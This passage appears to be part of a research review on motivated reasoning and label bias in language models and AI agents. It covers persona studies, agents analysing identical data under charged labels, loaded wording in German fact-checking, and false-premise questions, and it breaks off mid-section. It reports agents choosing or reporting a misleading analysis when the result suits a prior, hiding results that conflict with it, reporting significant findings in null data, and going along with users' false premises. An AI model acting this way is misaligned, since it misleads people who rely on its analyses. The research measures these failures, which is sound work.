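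Some of Kahan and colleagues' results suggest that prior beliefs matter. A participant with average politics and numeracy was 26 points more likely to read the gun table correctly when it showed that the ban raised crime. The researchers hadn't expected this, and suggest that many people on both sides already thought such a ban wouldn't work. Stagnaro and colleagues measured prior beliefs directly. People were about 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer matched their prior belief. Controlling for prior beliefs reduced the effect of political identity only from 9.3 to 8.1 points, which suggests that they don't fully explain the effect in people.

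A language model can have strong priors from its training text, but it faces no social consequences for giving an unpopular answer. Researchers looking for identity effects in models therefore often assign the model an identity.

### Models playing partisans

A persona is an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a conservative Republican. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) gave eight models eight personas covering four political and socio-demographic attributes. The models had to do two tasks from research on people: tell true headlines from false ones, and interpret numerical evidence, including evidence about gun control.

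Personas reduced the models' ability to tell true headlines from false ones by up to 9% compared with the same task without one. This is the more useful figure for questions about accuracy because it has a baseline, but it doesn't show a political direction. A model can get worse at this task by believing false headlines or by doubting true ones, and neither error necessarily favours its assigned party.

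Models given political personas were up to 90% more likely to interpret the gun control evidence correctly when the correct answer suited their assigned politics than when it didn't. The models had personas in both cases. The figure doesn't compare models with and without personas, or results on gun control with results on skin cream.

Suppose a model playing a conservative reads the gun table correctly 76% of the time when the ban raised crime and 40% of the time when the ban reduced it. The model is then 90% more likely to be right when the answer suits conservatives, and its overall accuracy is 58% if the two versions are equally common. If the model would also get 58% on both versions without a persona, the persona changes which version it gets wrong more often but not its overall error rate. Kahan and colleagues use similar wording for a difference in percentage points. If the 90% is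 meant that way, the gap would be far larger, for example between 5% and 95%.

Both figures are also maximums ("up to"), so the typical effect across the eight models and several personas could be much smaller.

Dash and colleagues also tried prompts designed to reduce the bias, but they were largely ineffective. So if a developer sets up a partisan character, adding an instruction to reason fairly may not correct how it interprets evidence.

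### Models without a persona

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) reran four political psychology experiments from 2013 to 2016 on models that were given no identity. James Druckman, who co-wrote three of the original studies, also worked on the rerun. The paper uses "base" models to mean only that the models had no persona. They were ordinary tuned versions, many of them small or already old by 2026.

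Two models came from each of five developers, one designed to reason at length before answering and one not: GPT-4o mini and o3-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash from Google, Claude 3 Haiku and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, Mistral 8x7B and Mistral Small 4 from Mistral, and Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B from Alibaba.

The original experiments had 8,558 participants in 73 conditions, which varied the information and cues given, such as which party backed a policy. Pate and colleagues sought 3,574 responses from each model, in roughly the original proportions. They then checked whether a model's average support for a policy rose and fell across conditions as people's did.

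The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is based on whether the model and the people rank each pair of conditions in the same order. Tau is 1 if the rankings always agree, −1 if they always disagree, and about 0 if there is no relationship. The researchers left a model out of a comparison if more than 10% of its answers were missing in any condition.

| Subject | How people responded | Models compared | Tau with people |
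| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 energy law | Followed their party more when told they would have to justify their party affiliation | 7 | −0.03 to 0.53 |
| Fracking and carbon nanotubes | Supported them less after politicized claims about the science; warnings and corrections helped | 4 | −0.02 to 0.50 |
| Oil drilling and the DREAM Act, an immigration bill | Followed their party when told that the parties were polarized | 4 | −0.26 to 0.31 |
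| Tax cuts and an education bill | Responded to party endorsements, polarization and personal stakes | 7 | −0.02 to 0.22 |

No model matched people well across the four experiments. Three of the 22 possible comparisons gave a statistically significant positive correlation. GPT-4o mini had the closest match, on the energy law, where it ranked about three-quarters of the pairs in the same order as people. But its correlation with people was negative on oil drilling and the DREAM Act.

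The models came closer to people in how they rated arguments for and against drilling and the DREAM Act. Six of the seven models with enough answers had significant correlations, from 0.38 to 0.52. None did on tax cuts and education. The tax and education experiment used the same arguments in every condition, so any change in people's ratings had to come from party cues or personal stakes. The drilling experiment also varied the arguments. The models may have responded to some of the content but not to the social pressure. Even that explanation is uncertain, because most of the models didn't consistently rate the arguments designed to be strong above the weak ones.

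The models lacked human-like motivated reasoning, but they still weren't good judges. People's support for a policy correlated closely with how strong they found the arguments for it (0.79 and 0.90 in the two experiments that measured both). The correlations were weaker for o3-mini (0.67 and 0.66) and much weaker for Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.38 and 0.39).

Missing answers also limit the results. Only GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B answered often enough to be included in all four experiments. Six models left many answers missing in the drilling and DREAM Act conditions that asked for an opinion without any arguments or party cues. Some of the other missing answers may be due to the limit on response length. The reasoning models often failed to answer within 1,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), so Pate and colleagues raised their limit to 2,000, but a few may still have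 run out of space.

The study's design may also partly explain the negative result. Telling people that they will have to justify their party affiliation works because they have one. A model without a persona has no party membership to defend, even if it gives left-leaning opinions. Where the original studies reported results by party, Pate and colleagues compared the models with Democrats, which accounts for the models' political leaning but not their lack of party loyalty.

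Pate and colleagues also gave some of the models demographic personas for the fracking and nanotube experiment, and the responses still didn't match people's. This is compatible with Dash and colleagues' results, because a persona can change which conclusion about guns a model reaches without making it respond to warnings and corrections as people do. Pate and colleagues mostly measured opinion, so their results provide little evidence about factual accuracy.

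### Acting the part

Suppose a developer tells a model to answer as a conservative Republican and shows it a table in which a gun ban reduced crime, and the model answers that the ban increased crime. It may have misread the table, or it may have correctly predicted what many conservatives would say. Most of Kahan and colleagues' participants got the task wrong, so an accurate imitation of them would usually get it wrong too. In that case, scoring the model against the correct reading of the table penalizes it for following instructions.

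The failure of the debiasing prompts is some evidence that the model isn't only acting, since a model that could work out the right answer might be expected to give it when told to set bias aside. But the model could also respond to such a prompt by playing a conservative who is trying to be fair. A better test would have the model answer in character, then drop the character and say what the table shows. If the second answer is right, the first was probably a performance. The skin cream table would also help, because a model that is only acting should read it as accurately with either party's persona as it does without one.

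There is more reason to doubt that models portray people accurately. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) found that a model given a physically disabled persona scored 33% lower on average across a range of reasoning tests than when given an able-bodied one. Physical disability is no reason to do worse on such tests, so the model was following a stereotype. Models given partisan personas could exaggerate the behavior of real partisans in the same way.

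*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) compared simulated respondents with real people in three surveys on misinformation. For GPT-5.1, the correlation between simulated and real belief in false claims was 0.26 on climate change, 0.19 on public health and 0.43 on pandemic politics in South Korea. Predictions from these simulations about which people believe false claims would often be wrong.

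A deeper reply to the role-play objection is that people may also be playing a role. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) models human behaviour as an answer to the question "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" If this is right, a Republican reading the gun table and a model playing one have more in common than the objection assumes. But the person's party identity persists, while a developer can remove the model's by deleting a sentence. For judging how accurate a chatbot is by default, that difference matters more than whether the underlying processes are alike.

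Persona results matter most where developers use personas, such as simulated voters, simulated survey respondents and characters with political views. They may also matter when a chatbot adapts to a user's apparent politics, though nobody has told it to play a part. Tests that give an AI agent a full dataset and no persona, as Yang did with the throat cancer records, are more informative about default answers.

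## The same data under neutral and charged labels

An AI agent is a language model that can open files, write and run code, and choose its own next step. Yang gave four agents the same synthetic data under different labels. The agents were Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. Yang gave them no persona and no hint about which conclusion to reach. The design resembles the skin cream and gun law experiment, except that the agents also had to decide how to analyse the data.

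| Question | Least plausible label | Neutral label | Most plausible label | True answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does an exposure cause throat cancer? | Covid-19 vaccination | Exposure X | Alcohol use | Yes, odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9 |
| Did fraud add more than 0.5 points to the winner's margin? | United States, 2024 | Country X, 2024 | Venezuela, 2024 | Yes, about 0.9 points |
| Would an attacker probably win decisively in 2028? | China against Taiwan | State A against an island, State B | Turkey against Cyprus | Yes, 58% chance |

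Yang generated ten versions of the data for each question and ran every agent five times on each version under each label. This gave 50 runs for each combination of agent, question and label, and 1,800 in total. Every run ended with an estimate and a required "yes" or "no" answer.

### Ranking the agents' beliefs

Before the agents saw any data, Yang had them compare the three claims within each subject, two at a time, and pick the likelier one. One comparison, for instance, was between the claim that Covid-19 vaccination raises the risk of throat cancer and the claim that regular alcohol use does. Yang varied the question, the phrasing of the claims and their order, which gave 162 comparisons per subject. A Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking players from match results, then assigned each claim a strength θ such that

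$$\Pr(j \text{ beats } k) = \frac{e^{\theta_j}}{e^{\theta_j} + e^{\theta_k}}$$

The rankings matched the table above in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was GPT-5.6 Sol, which rated the unnamed State A less likely to win than China.

These strengths show how consistently an agent ranks two claims, not how far apart it places them. An agent that always picks the claim it considers more probable will make the same choices whether it puts the two at 51% and 49% or at 99% and 1%. Yang found that label effects were generally larger where the strengths were further apart. That links the effects to prior beliefs, but it can't show whether an agent gave its prior the right weight.

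### The throat cancer task

In the medical task, the agent estimates an odds ratio, which is the odds of cancer among exposed people divided by the odds among everyone else. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Exposed people may already have been older or sicker, so the agent needs to adjust for characteristics recorded before the exposure. This adjusted analysis recovers the true ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9.

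The files also record doctor visits and medications during follow-up, after the exposure. Adjusting for these shrinks the estimate, and some analyses that include them show no effect or a protective one. To see how this can happen, suppose an exposure damages the throat, and people with a damaged throat see doctors more often and develop cancer more often.

| Cancer cases | Many visits | Few visits | Everyone |
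| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed | 30 of 600 (5%) | 4 of 400 (1%) | 34 of 1,000 (3.4%) |
| Not exposed | 10 of 200 (5%) | 8 of 800 (1%) | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) |

The odds ratio is about 1.9 overall but exactly 1 among people with the same level of visits, because the damage causes the extra visits. An analyst who compares only people with similar levels of visits will conclude that the exposure is harmless.

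Yang also did another 600 runs on a null version of the task, in which the exposure has no effect. The baseline analysis again gives the right answer, but adjusting for the follow-up measures can now make the exposure look harmful. This could happen if exposed people avoided doctors while people with early cancer saw them more. Exposed people with an average number of visits would then be sicker than unexposed people with the same number.

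### Results by agent

Given the same numbers, GLM-5.2 concluded that the exposure causes cancer in 100% of runs with the alcohol label and 12% of runs with the vaccine label, a gap of 88 points. The table shows this gap for each agent, followed by the share of "yes" answers in the null version, where every "yes" is wrong.

| Agent | Harmful version: alcohol minus vaccine (points) | Null version: vaccine | Null version: exposure X | Null version: alcohol |
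| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 | 0% | 12% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70 | 2% | 26% | 46% |
| GLM-5.2 | 88 | 18% | 52% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No clear gap | 26% | 40% | 32% |

The vaccine label made three of the agents much less accurate when the exposure was harmful and more accurate in the null version, where it wasn't. GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions hardly depended on the label in the harmful version, but in the null version it was wrong in about 33% of runs, averaged over the three labels, compared with 12% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 25% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

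The other two subjects showed the same general pattern. In the election task, agents could compare the disputed race with earlier elections or with another race on the same ballot. Some of these comparisons give the true 0.9 points, while others give less than 0.5. The agents estimated more manipulation when the election was in Venezuela than when it was in the United States, and even GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions shifted somewhat in this task.

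The military task combined 31 historical cases, 76 expert assessments and 736 simulation runs, with results on both sides of 50%. The agents gave Turkey better odds than China, although GPT-5.6 Sol's yes-or-no answers changed little.

### Three levels of effect

Yang distinguishes three levels of behaviour, each requiring more evidence than the last. A framing effect means only that the conclusion changes with the label. In a prior-aligned framing effect, the conclusion moves towards what the agent already believed. Motivated reasoning requires signs that the analysis itself was selective.

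The main results show an effect in line with prior beliefs. To look for motivated reasoning, Yang examined what agents did after first running the baseline analysis, and compared the harmful version with the null version. An agent that thinks vaccine studies, unlike alcohol studies, need an adjustment for follow-up visits should make that adjustment whatever the result. If it adjusts only when that removes an unwelcome result, it is choosing its method based on the result.

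The table gives the alcohol figure first and the vaccine figure second. A command is an instruction that the agent runs on the computer. The last two columns cover analyses that include the misleading follow-up measures.

| Version and agent | Commands after the baseline analysis | Last analysis misleading | Reported analysis misleading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful: Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.08 / 4.48 | 26% / 52% | 6% / 66% |
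| Harmful: Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.96 / 19.24 | 4% / 10% | 0% / 8% |
| Harmful: GLM-5.2 | 1.92 / 4.18 | 4% / 52% | 40% / 72% |
| Harmful: GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.98 / 5.18 | 8% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| Null: Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.65 / 1.52 | 8% / 4% | 0% / 0% |
| Null: Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.56 / 14.24 | 20% / 6% | 12% / 0% |
| Null: GLM-5.2 | 3.67 / 3.22 | 22% / 4% | 20% / 0% |
| Null: GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.80 / 5.14 | 2% / 12% | 0% / 0% |

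The most convincing results are for Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 under the vaccine label. In the harmful version, where the misleading adjustment made the vaccine look safer, Claude reported it in 66% of runs and GLM in 72%. In the null version, where it would have made the vaccine look dangerous, neither agent reported it in 50 runs. A fixed belief about how to analyse vaccine data can't easily explain this difference.

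The command counts are weaker evidence. Yang notes that three of the four agents ran more commands under the vaccine label in the harmful version and under the alcohol label in the null version. But in the null version, only Gemini's difference was sizeable, at 3.3 commands. The difference was 0.13 for Claude and 0.45 for GLM, and the table gives no margins of error.

The choice of adjustment also explains little of Gemini's behaviour. Its 70-point gap means it answered "no" in at least 70% of vaccine runs in the harmful version, but it reported the misleading adjustment in only 8%. It therefore answered "no" without relying on that adjustment in at least 62% of runs. In the null version, Claude seems to have interpreted similar estimates differently depending on the label, as an analyst with a strong prior would, rather than analysing the data selectively. Its average odds ratios were nearly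 the same under all three labels and it never reported the misleading adjustment, but it answered "yes" in 24% of alcohol runs and 0% of vaccine runs.

### A rational analyst could also switch methods

The reversal between versions is less decisive than it looks, because an analyst who cares only about accuracy can use a result to judge a method. Suppose such an analyst is 90% sure that the baseline analysis is right and gives the follow-up adjustment the other 10%. The analyst also thinks there is a 1% chance that the vaccine causes throat cancer. The baseline analysis then shows harm and the other shows none. If exactly one of them is right, the odds that it is the baseline analysis are

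$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.1 \times 0.99} \approx \frac{1}{11}$$

The analyst now favours the follow-up adjustment by 11 to 1, because the baseline result is so hard to believe. If the analyst starts out 95% sure that alcohol causes cancer, the odds for alcohol are 171 to 1 in favour of the baseline analysis. In the null version, the same reasoning gives odds of 891 to 1 for the baseline analysis on the vaccine and about 2 to 1 for the follow-up adjustment on alcohol. The agents' preferences reversed in the same direction.

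Yang is therefore right to call the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive. The charitable explanation depends on giving the follow-up adjustment a fair chance of being right, and according to the codebook, both measures came from the follow-up period. But the task defined the outcome as a first recorded diagnosis. If vaccinated people see doctors more often, more of their cancers may be found, and an analyst could reasonably adjust for visits to correct for that. Even if the agents' behaviour was biased, it would count as confirmation bias rather than motivated reasoning under Kahan's definitions, because nothing in the experiment shows that they had a goal other than accuracy.

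Varying when agents learn what the data describe could better separate Bayesian updating from motivated reasoning. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) varied the order in which people received information. Order shouldn't affect a Bayesian's final belief, but it can matter if one piece of information changes how a person wants to read the next. Similarly, some agents could analyse the data as "exposure X" and learn afterwards that X was a vaccine, while others learned this at the start. If the two groups reached different final conclusions, Bayesian updating couldn't explain the difference.

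### When a prior should count

There is a good argument for letting the label affect the conclusion. A single dataset with an odds ratio of 1.85 shouldn't convince anyone that vaccines cause throat cancer if much other evidence indicates they don't. Unmeasured differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people could explain the association. Labels also carry useful information. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) tested how well language models predict numbers from a few examples. With five examples, the models' weighted percentage error was 8.8 points lower with real variable names than with anonymous ones.

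How much a prior helps depends on how often it is right. Yang's figures for Claude Opus 4.8 imply that the vaccine label would give more correct answers than the alcohol label if fewer than about 22% of datasets contained a real harm. For Gemini and GLM, the threshold is about 39%. The share of real vaccines that cause throat cancer is presumably far below either figure, so these priors would usually make the agents more accurate outside the laboratory.

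The main reply is that the user asked what a particular dataset shows. Suppose a safety officer already thinks there is a 1% chance of harm, and the data are ten times as likely if the harm is real. Her estimate should rise to about 9%. If the agent has the same prior and reports only "no effect", she has no reason to raise her estimate and may lower it. She then counts the same prior twice, once through the agent's report and once in her own estimate.

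The problem gets worse if every study goes through the same agent. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, explains that someone who weighs new evidence entirely by their existing beliefs will never change their mind, however good the evidence, while someone who does so partly will reach the truth more slowly. Safety studies are meant to detect the rare case in which the existing belief is wrong, and in the harmful version GLM-5.2 missed it in 88% of vaccine runs.

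Yang's prompt does give the Bayesian side some support. Yang presented the dataset as a way to answer a safety question, but asked for a yes or no reflecting the agent's "best causal interpretation", which could reasonably include outside knowledge. The defence is weaker for the odds ratio, a narrower request for a figure from the data. An agent could report 1.85, explain that it doubts the association is causal, and answer "no", so that the user sees both the evidence and the prior. Instead, three agents reported lower average odds ratios for the vaccine than for alcohol, which hides the disagreement between the data and the prior.

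### Plausibility and politics

The claim that a vaccine causes throat cancer is both more politically charged and much less plausible than the claim that alcohol does. Yang's labels change both things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect is due to politics. The same is true of elections, since Venezuela's official result in 2024 was widely disputed. The label "Exposure X" removes both the political charge and the information about plausibility, so it can't separate their effects either.

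Agents resist implausible results even in nonpolitical subjects. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents multiple-choice questions about data on single cells, such as which gene marks a certain type of cell. They then edited the data so that a different answer became correct. Three Claude models followed the edited data in only 61% of runs. In 30%, they kept the original answer, usually without mentioning a conflict.

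When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions, the share of runs that followed the reversed data rose from 58% to 93%. Accuracy on the unedited data barely changed, so the agents could already do the analysis with the original names. When the agents had no data, the codes lowered their accuracy from 87% to 27%, which confirms that the codes had removed most of what the agents could recall. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the reversed data in 65% of its runs across all the questions, so its consistency in Yang's medical task didn't extend to gene data.

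An experiment could isolate the effect of political charge by using labels that are equally implausible but differ in how politically charged they are. For example, it might compare a Covid-19 vaccine with a tetanus vaccine, after checking that the agents rate both as equally unlikely to cause throat cancer. If the agents rejected the result showing harm equally often for both, the experiment would show no separate effect of political charge.

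### Agents with an assigned belief

Other experiments keep the data and the question fixed and vary the opinion given to the agent. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents the same international survey and told some to believe that immigration strengthens support for the welfare state and others that it weakens that support. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds, then chose one to report.

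In the first round, the pro-immigration and anti-immigration agents got almost identical results. The gap grew over the following rounds as the agents tried different kinds of models, and grew again when they chose what to report. For example, two agents found nearly the same weak negative association. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence for its view, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Either choice can look reasonable on its own. Across this and three other subjects, 86% of the reports passed an AI review for major errors. Human reviewers checked a sample of 40 reports, and most of them approved 31.

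Miao and colleagues report that the gap between their agents was 72% as large as one between human researchers. The human gap comes from *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026), which studied 158 researchers in 71 teams who had stated their position on immigration policy before analysing the same data. The human figure may be unreliable. *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) found that a coding error had effectively excluded 80 results that went against the pattern. With the error corrected, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. The error doesn't affect the gap between agents, which also appeared after Miao and colleagues had scrambled the data to remove any real relationship.

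Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, got a different result on the same immigration question. They ran Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, 20 times each. An assigned anti-immigration view changed which methods the agents used, but not their overall estimates or conclusions. An explicit instruction to look for support for the hypothesis, however, raised Claude Code's share of supportive conclusions from 10% to 90%, while its estimates stayed essentially the same.

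*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) also found that stating an expectation affects agents' conclusions less than instructing them to confirm it. In about 5,000 runs on three datasets, describing a hypothesis as plausible or implausible changed the conclusions only modestly. The share of supportive conclusions differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical agents and those encouraged to search hard for confirmation.

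The way agents report results may explain some of the disagreement. Miao and colleagues had each agent fit 100 models and report one, so even a slight preference could affect the final answer. The agents that Alizadeh and colleagues tested drew a conclusion from many estimates together, which gave them less opportunity to select a result they preferred.

An opinion in a prompt may also affect a model less than one it learned in training. Yang did not tell the agents what to believe, yet found gaps of 70 to 88 points for three of them. This comparison is only suggestive, because the claims about vaccines and alcohol differ much more in plausibility than opposing views about immigration and welfare do.

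### Room for choice

A label can affect an analysis only where the agent has choices to make, and seemingly minor choices can change the result a lot. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 agents test the same six hypotheses about financial markets. For the trend in trading volume, the choice between measuring volume in dollars and measuring it in shares accounted for 95% of the variation between agents' estimates.

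Agents can choose an analysis because of its result even when they have no political view to defend. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, asked agents for a compelling finding in simulated data with no real effects. Four frontier agents reported a statistically significant result in 54% to 98% of runs. On real data about immigration and welfare, a GPT-6 model was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant, even though it had explicitly tried to limit its search. The researchers detected this by resetting the agent and running it again on parts of the data. The same method could test whether an agent's choices depend more on the result under a charged label than under a neutral one.

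Yang tested whether clearer instructions reduce the label effect, using GLM-5.2 and the harmful version of the cancer task. With the original instructions, the model answered correctly 12% of the time under the vaccine label and 100% of the time under the alcohol label. Adding a sentence that the goal was the total causal effect of the exposure raised the vaccine figure to 28%, and also making clear that the follow-up measures came after the exposure raised it to 46%. The alcohol figure stayed at 100%, so the gap fell from 88 points to 72 and then 54. The difference in average odds ratios between the two labels fell from about 0.41 to 0.33 and then 0.15.

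Clearer timing may not explain all of the last improvement. Yang also changed the outcome from a first recorded diagnosis to cancer itself, which removed the argument that adjusting for visits corrects for better detection. Even then, GLM-5.2 answered "no" in 54% of vaccine runs, although its odds ratios were now much closer to those for alcohol. The clearer instructions apparently corrected its estimate more than they changed its conclusion.

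## Loaded wording and false premises

Yang's labels changed the subject of the data, and harm from a vaccine is less plausible than the same harm from alcohol. Researchers can make a smaller change by keeping the subject and replacing a single word. Germans pay *Sozialabgaben*, or social contributions, towards health care and pensions. People on the economic right sometimes call the same payments *Zwangsabgaben*, or compulsory levies. Two sentences that differ only in this word are a minimal pair. They make the same factual claim with different political connotations, so a reliable fact-checker should give both the same verdict.

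### Euphemisms and insults in German claims

For *PolBiX*, Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025) built 930 minimal pairs in German. They collected 126 euphemisms and harsh terms from theses, articles and Wikipedia, and had GPT-4o mini generate 450 more with their counterparts. They then searched tweets, news articles and fact-checked claims for sentences containing one of these words, and swapped the word for its counterpart.

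Most of the swaps changed the meaning. One annotator read all 3,677 resulting pairs and judged 31.4% of them factually alike. A second annotator agreed on about four-fifths of those, which left the 930 pairs. The annotators rejected a pair if one word had a narrower meaning than the other. For example, "Hartz IV" was one particular German benefit, so it can't replace "social assistance" in a claim about how much a family receives. They also rejected swaps inside direct quotations.

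Another rule allowed more doubtful pairs. Annotators counted two claims as equivalent if the only change was an insult added to a word, so "puppet government" could replace "government". But "puppet government" also means that somebody else controls the government. A model that accepts a claim about the government and rejects the same claim about the puppet government may be responding to this difference in meaning.

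Five annotators also labelled whether the new word in each pair was further left or right than the old one, and whether either word was judgmental, meaning that it contained an opinion. "Dirt slingers", for coal power plants, is judgmental. The annotators often disagreed about political direction. Their agreement was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This disagreement makes any effect of political direction harder to detect.

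Six models judged each claim true or false, three times per version. Jakob and colleagues used a logistic regression to estimate how the new word changed the odds of a "true" verdict, controlling for the model's verdict on the original claim. The multipliers below are calculated from their coefficients. A multiplier of 0.5 means the new word halves the odds that the model calls the claim true, and 1 means it has no effect.

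| Model | Judgmental new word, plain prompt | Judgmental new word, objectivity prompt | Right- instead of left-leaning word, plain prompt | Right- instead of left-leaning word, objectivity prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| o4-mini | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 1.54 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 1.05 |
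| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.54 | – | 0.57 | – |

If a model would call a rewritten claim true 70% of the time when the new word is not judgmental, a judgmental word would lower this to 56% for Llama 4 Maverick and 23% for o4-mini. Jakob and colleagues also ran the regression separately for social and economic subjects, which gives 33 comparisons in all. Judgmental words had a statistically significant effect in 32 of them. Political direction had one in only six, of which four favoured left-leaning words and two favoured right-leaning ones. Political direction still mattered a good deal for some models. For Llama 4 Maverick, it had about as much effect as judgmental wording.

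Jakob and colleagues suggest that judgmental words matter because emotional language is rarer in reliable texts. If so, tone is a sensible clue for a model that can't check a claim. Many of these claims would be hard to check because they were single sentences from news articles or tweets, often without the date or context. The data set labels 62% of the claims true. With the original wording, GPT-4o mini gave an average truth score of 0.76 and o4-mini gave 0.27, where 1 means "true" every time. Such a large gap suggests a lot of guessing. Testing the effect of tone separately on claims whose facts a model can demonstrably recall and claims whose facts it can't would show whether tone matters mainly for the second group.

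The effect on accuracy is also smaller than the effect on verdicts. Harsh wording makes models more likely to answer "false", which causes errors on true claims but corrects errors on false ones. If 10% of verdicts on each kind of claim changed from "true" to "false", accuracy would fall by 10 percentage points on the 577 true claims and rise by 10 on the 353 false ones, an overall drop of about 2.4 points.

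The objectivity prompt, which added an instruction to judge "objectively and independently of opinions or political interpretation", didn't reliably help. The effect of judgmental words shrank for three models and grew for two. Llama 3.3 favoured left-leaning words overall with the plain prompt, but with the added instruction it favoured right-leaning words on economic subjects. Llama 4 Maverick failed to give a valid answer to 92% of the objectivity prompts, compared with 15% of the plain ones, so Jakob and colleagues left those results out. They think the failures may reflect caution.

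### Questions that assume a falsehood

Unlike fact-checking prompts, some questions assume that a claim is true. Suppose a user asks whether voters have noticed that Germany's centre-right CDU/CSU wants to replace the euro with a national currency. Answering either "yes" or "no" implies that the party wants this. It doesn't, so a helpful reply has to challenge the question. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition, and verbs such as "notice", "realise" and "regret" create one.

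A model might accept a false premise because it doesn't know the fact, or it might know the fact and still not correct the user. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* separates these explanations by first asking the model about the same fact directly. The facts come from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German voting advice tool, and cover 38 policy proposals from before the 2024 European election. The parties gave their own positions on these proposals, so the answer key is unusually hard to dispute. The test covers the left-wing Die Linke, the centre-left SPD, the CDU/CSU and the far-right AfD.

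For each position, the researchers asked two direct questions, one whose correct answer was "yes" and one whose correct answer was "no". They then asked six loaded questions that presupposed the opposite of the truth, each with a different verb. GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B answered every question three times.

The two direct questions therefore gave six answers per position, and the number of correct ones determined the model's belief group:

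| Correct direct answers | Belief group |
| --- | --- |
| 0–1 | False belief |
| 2–3 | No belief or a weak one |
| 4–5 | Moderate belief |
| 6 | Strong correct belief |

Human annotators then scored the replies to the loaded questions, giving 2 points for rejecting the false premise, 1 for being imprecise and 0 for accepting the premise. If the model said it lacked the knowledge to answer, that also counted as a rejection. The grounding score is the sum over the three replies, from 0 (the model accepted the premise every time) to 6 (it rejected the premise every time).

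| | Direct, answer "yes": correct | Direct, answer "no": correct | Loaded: premise rejected | Loaded: imprecise | Loaded: premise accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 20.5% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.7% | 50.2% | 20.7% | 48.1% | 31.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 43.1% | 10.4% | 25.5% | 64.1% |

Knowledge helped GPT-4o, but even when it had answered all six direct questions correctly, it got the full grounding score on only 52.7% of the loaded questions. When it had a false belief, it accepted the premise all three times on 85.4% of the loaded questions. Llama 3 8B improved only slightly with knowledge and mostly gave vague replies.

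A tendency to agree with the user probably explains some of these failures. GPT-4o and Mistral 7B did much better on direct questions when the right answer was "yes". This tendency also makes the belief groups harder to interpret. A model that answers "yes" to all six direct questions gets three right, which puts it in the same weak group as a model that answers at random.

### False claims about the AfD

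GPT-4o rejected false premises about the AfD more readily than its knowledge seemed to justify. In the weak-knowledge group, it got the full grounding score on 25% of the AfD questions, whereas its most common score across all parties was 0. In the moderate group, its most common score on AfD questions was only 3, so its rejections didn't rise steadily with knowledge. In the strong group, it got the full score on 56.9% of questions about the AfD and 51.6% of those about Die Linke. The researchers note that both parties are controversial, so GPT-4o may be more likely to reject claims about controversial parties in general.

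This made GPT-4o more accurate about the AfD here, though it looks like political bias. One false premise was that the AfD opposes permanent border controls within the EU, which isn't necessarily an insult. The party supports such controls, so a user who believed the premise was better off with a model that corrected it.

The habit would cause errors if GPT-4o also rejected true statements about the AfD. The researchers collected replies to loaded questions with true premises but didn't analyse them, so the published results don't show whether GPT-4o was using good judgement or reflexively contradicting anything said about the party. The AfD figures are also based on at most 38 policy positions. GPT-4o had some false beliefs about the two left-leaning parties but none about the AfD or the CDU/CSU, which is hard to explain as a simple left-wing bias in its knowledge.

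The study also doesn't show that politics makes loaded questions harder, because every question was political. GPT-4o might be just as likely to leave a user's mistake about the rules of a football league uncorrected. To measure an accuracy gap, researchers would need loaded questions on nonpolitical subjects that the model answers equally well when the wording is neutral.

### Requests for a false account

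Ortu and colleagues also tested prompts that pushed for the distorted version of history, for example by asking for a patriotic perspective or a defence of the country against false accusations. They used Gemma 3 27B to write these prompts about the same 500 events, and in the same 11 formats, as the neutral prompts described earlier. With the neutral prompts, about 11% to 32% of replies were non-factual (not closer to the accepted account than to the distorted one), depending on the model.

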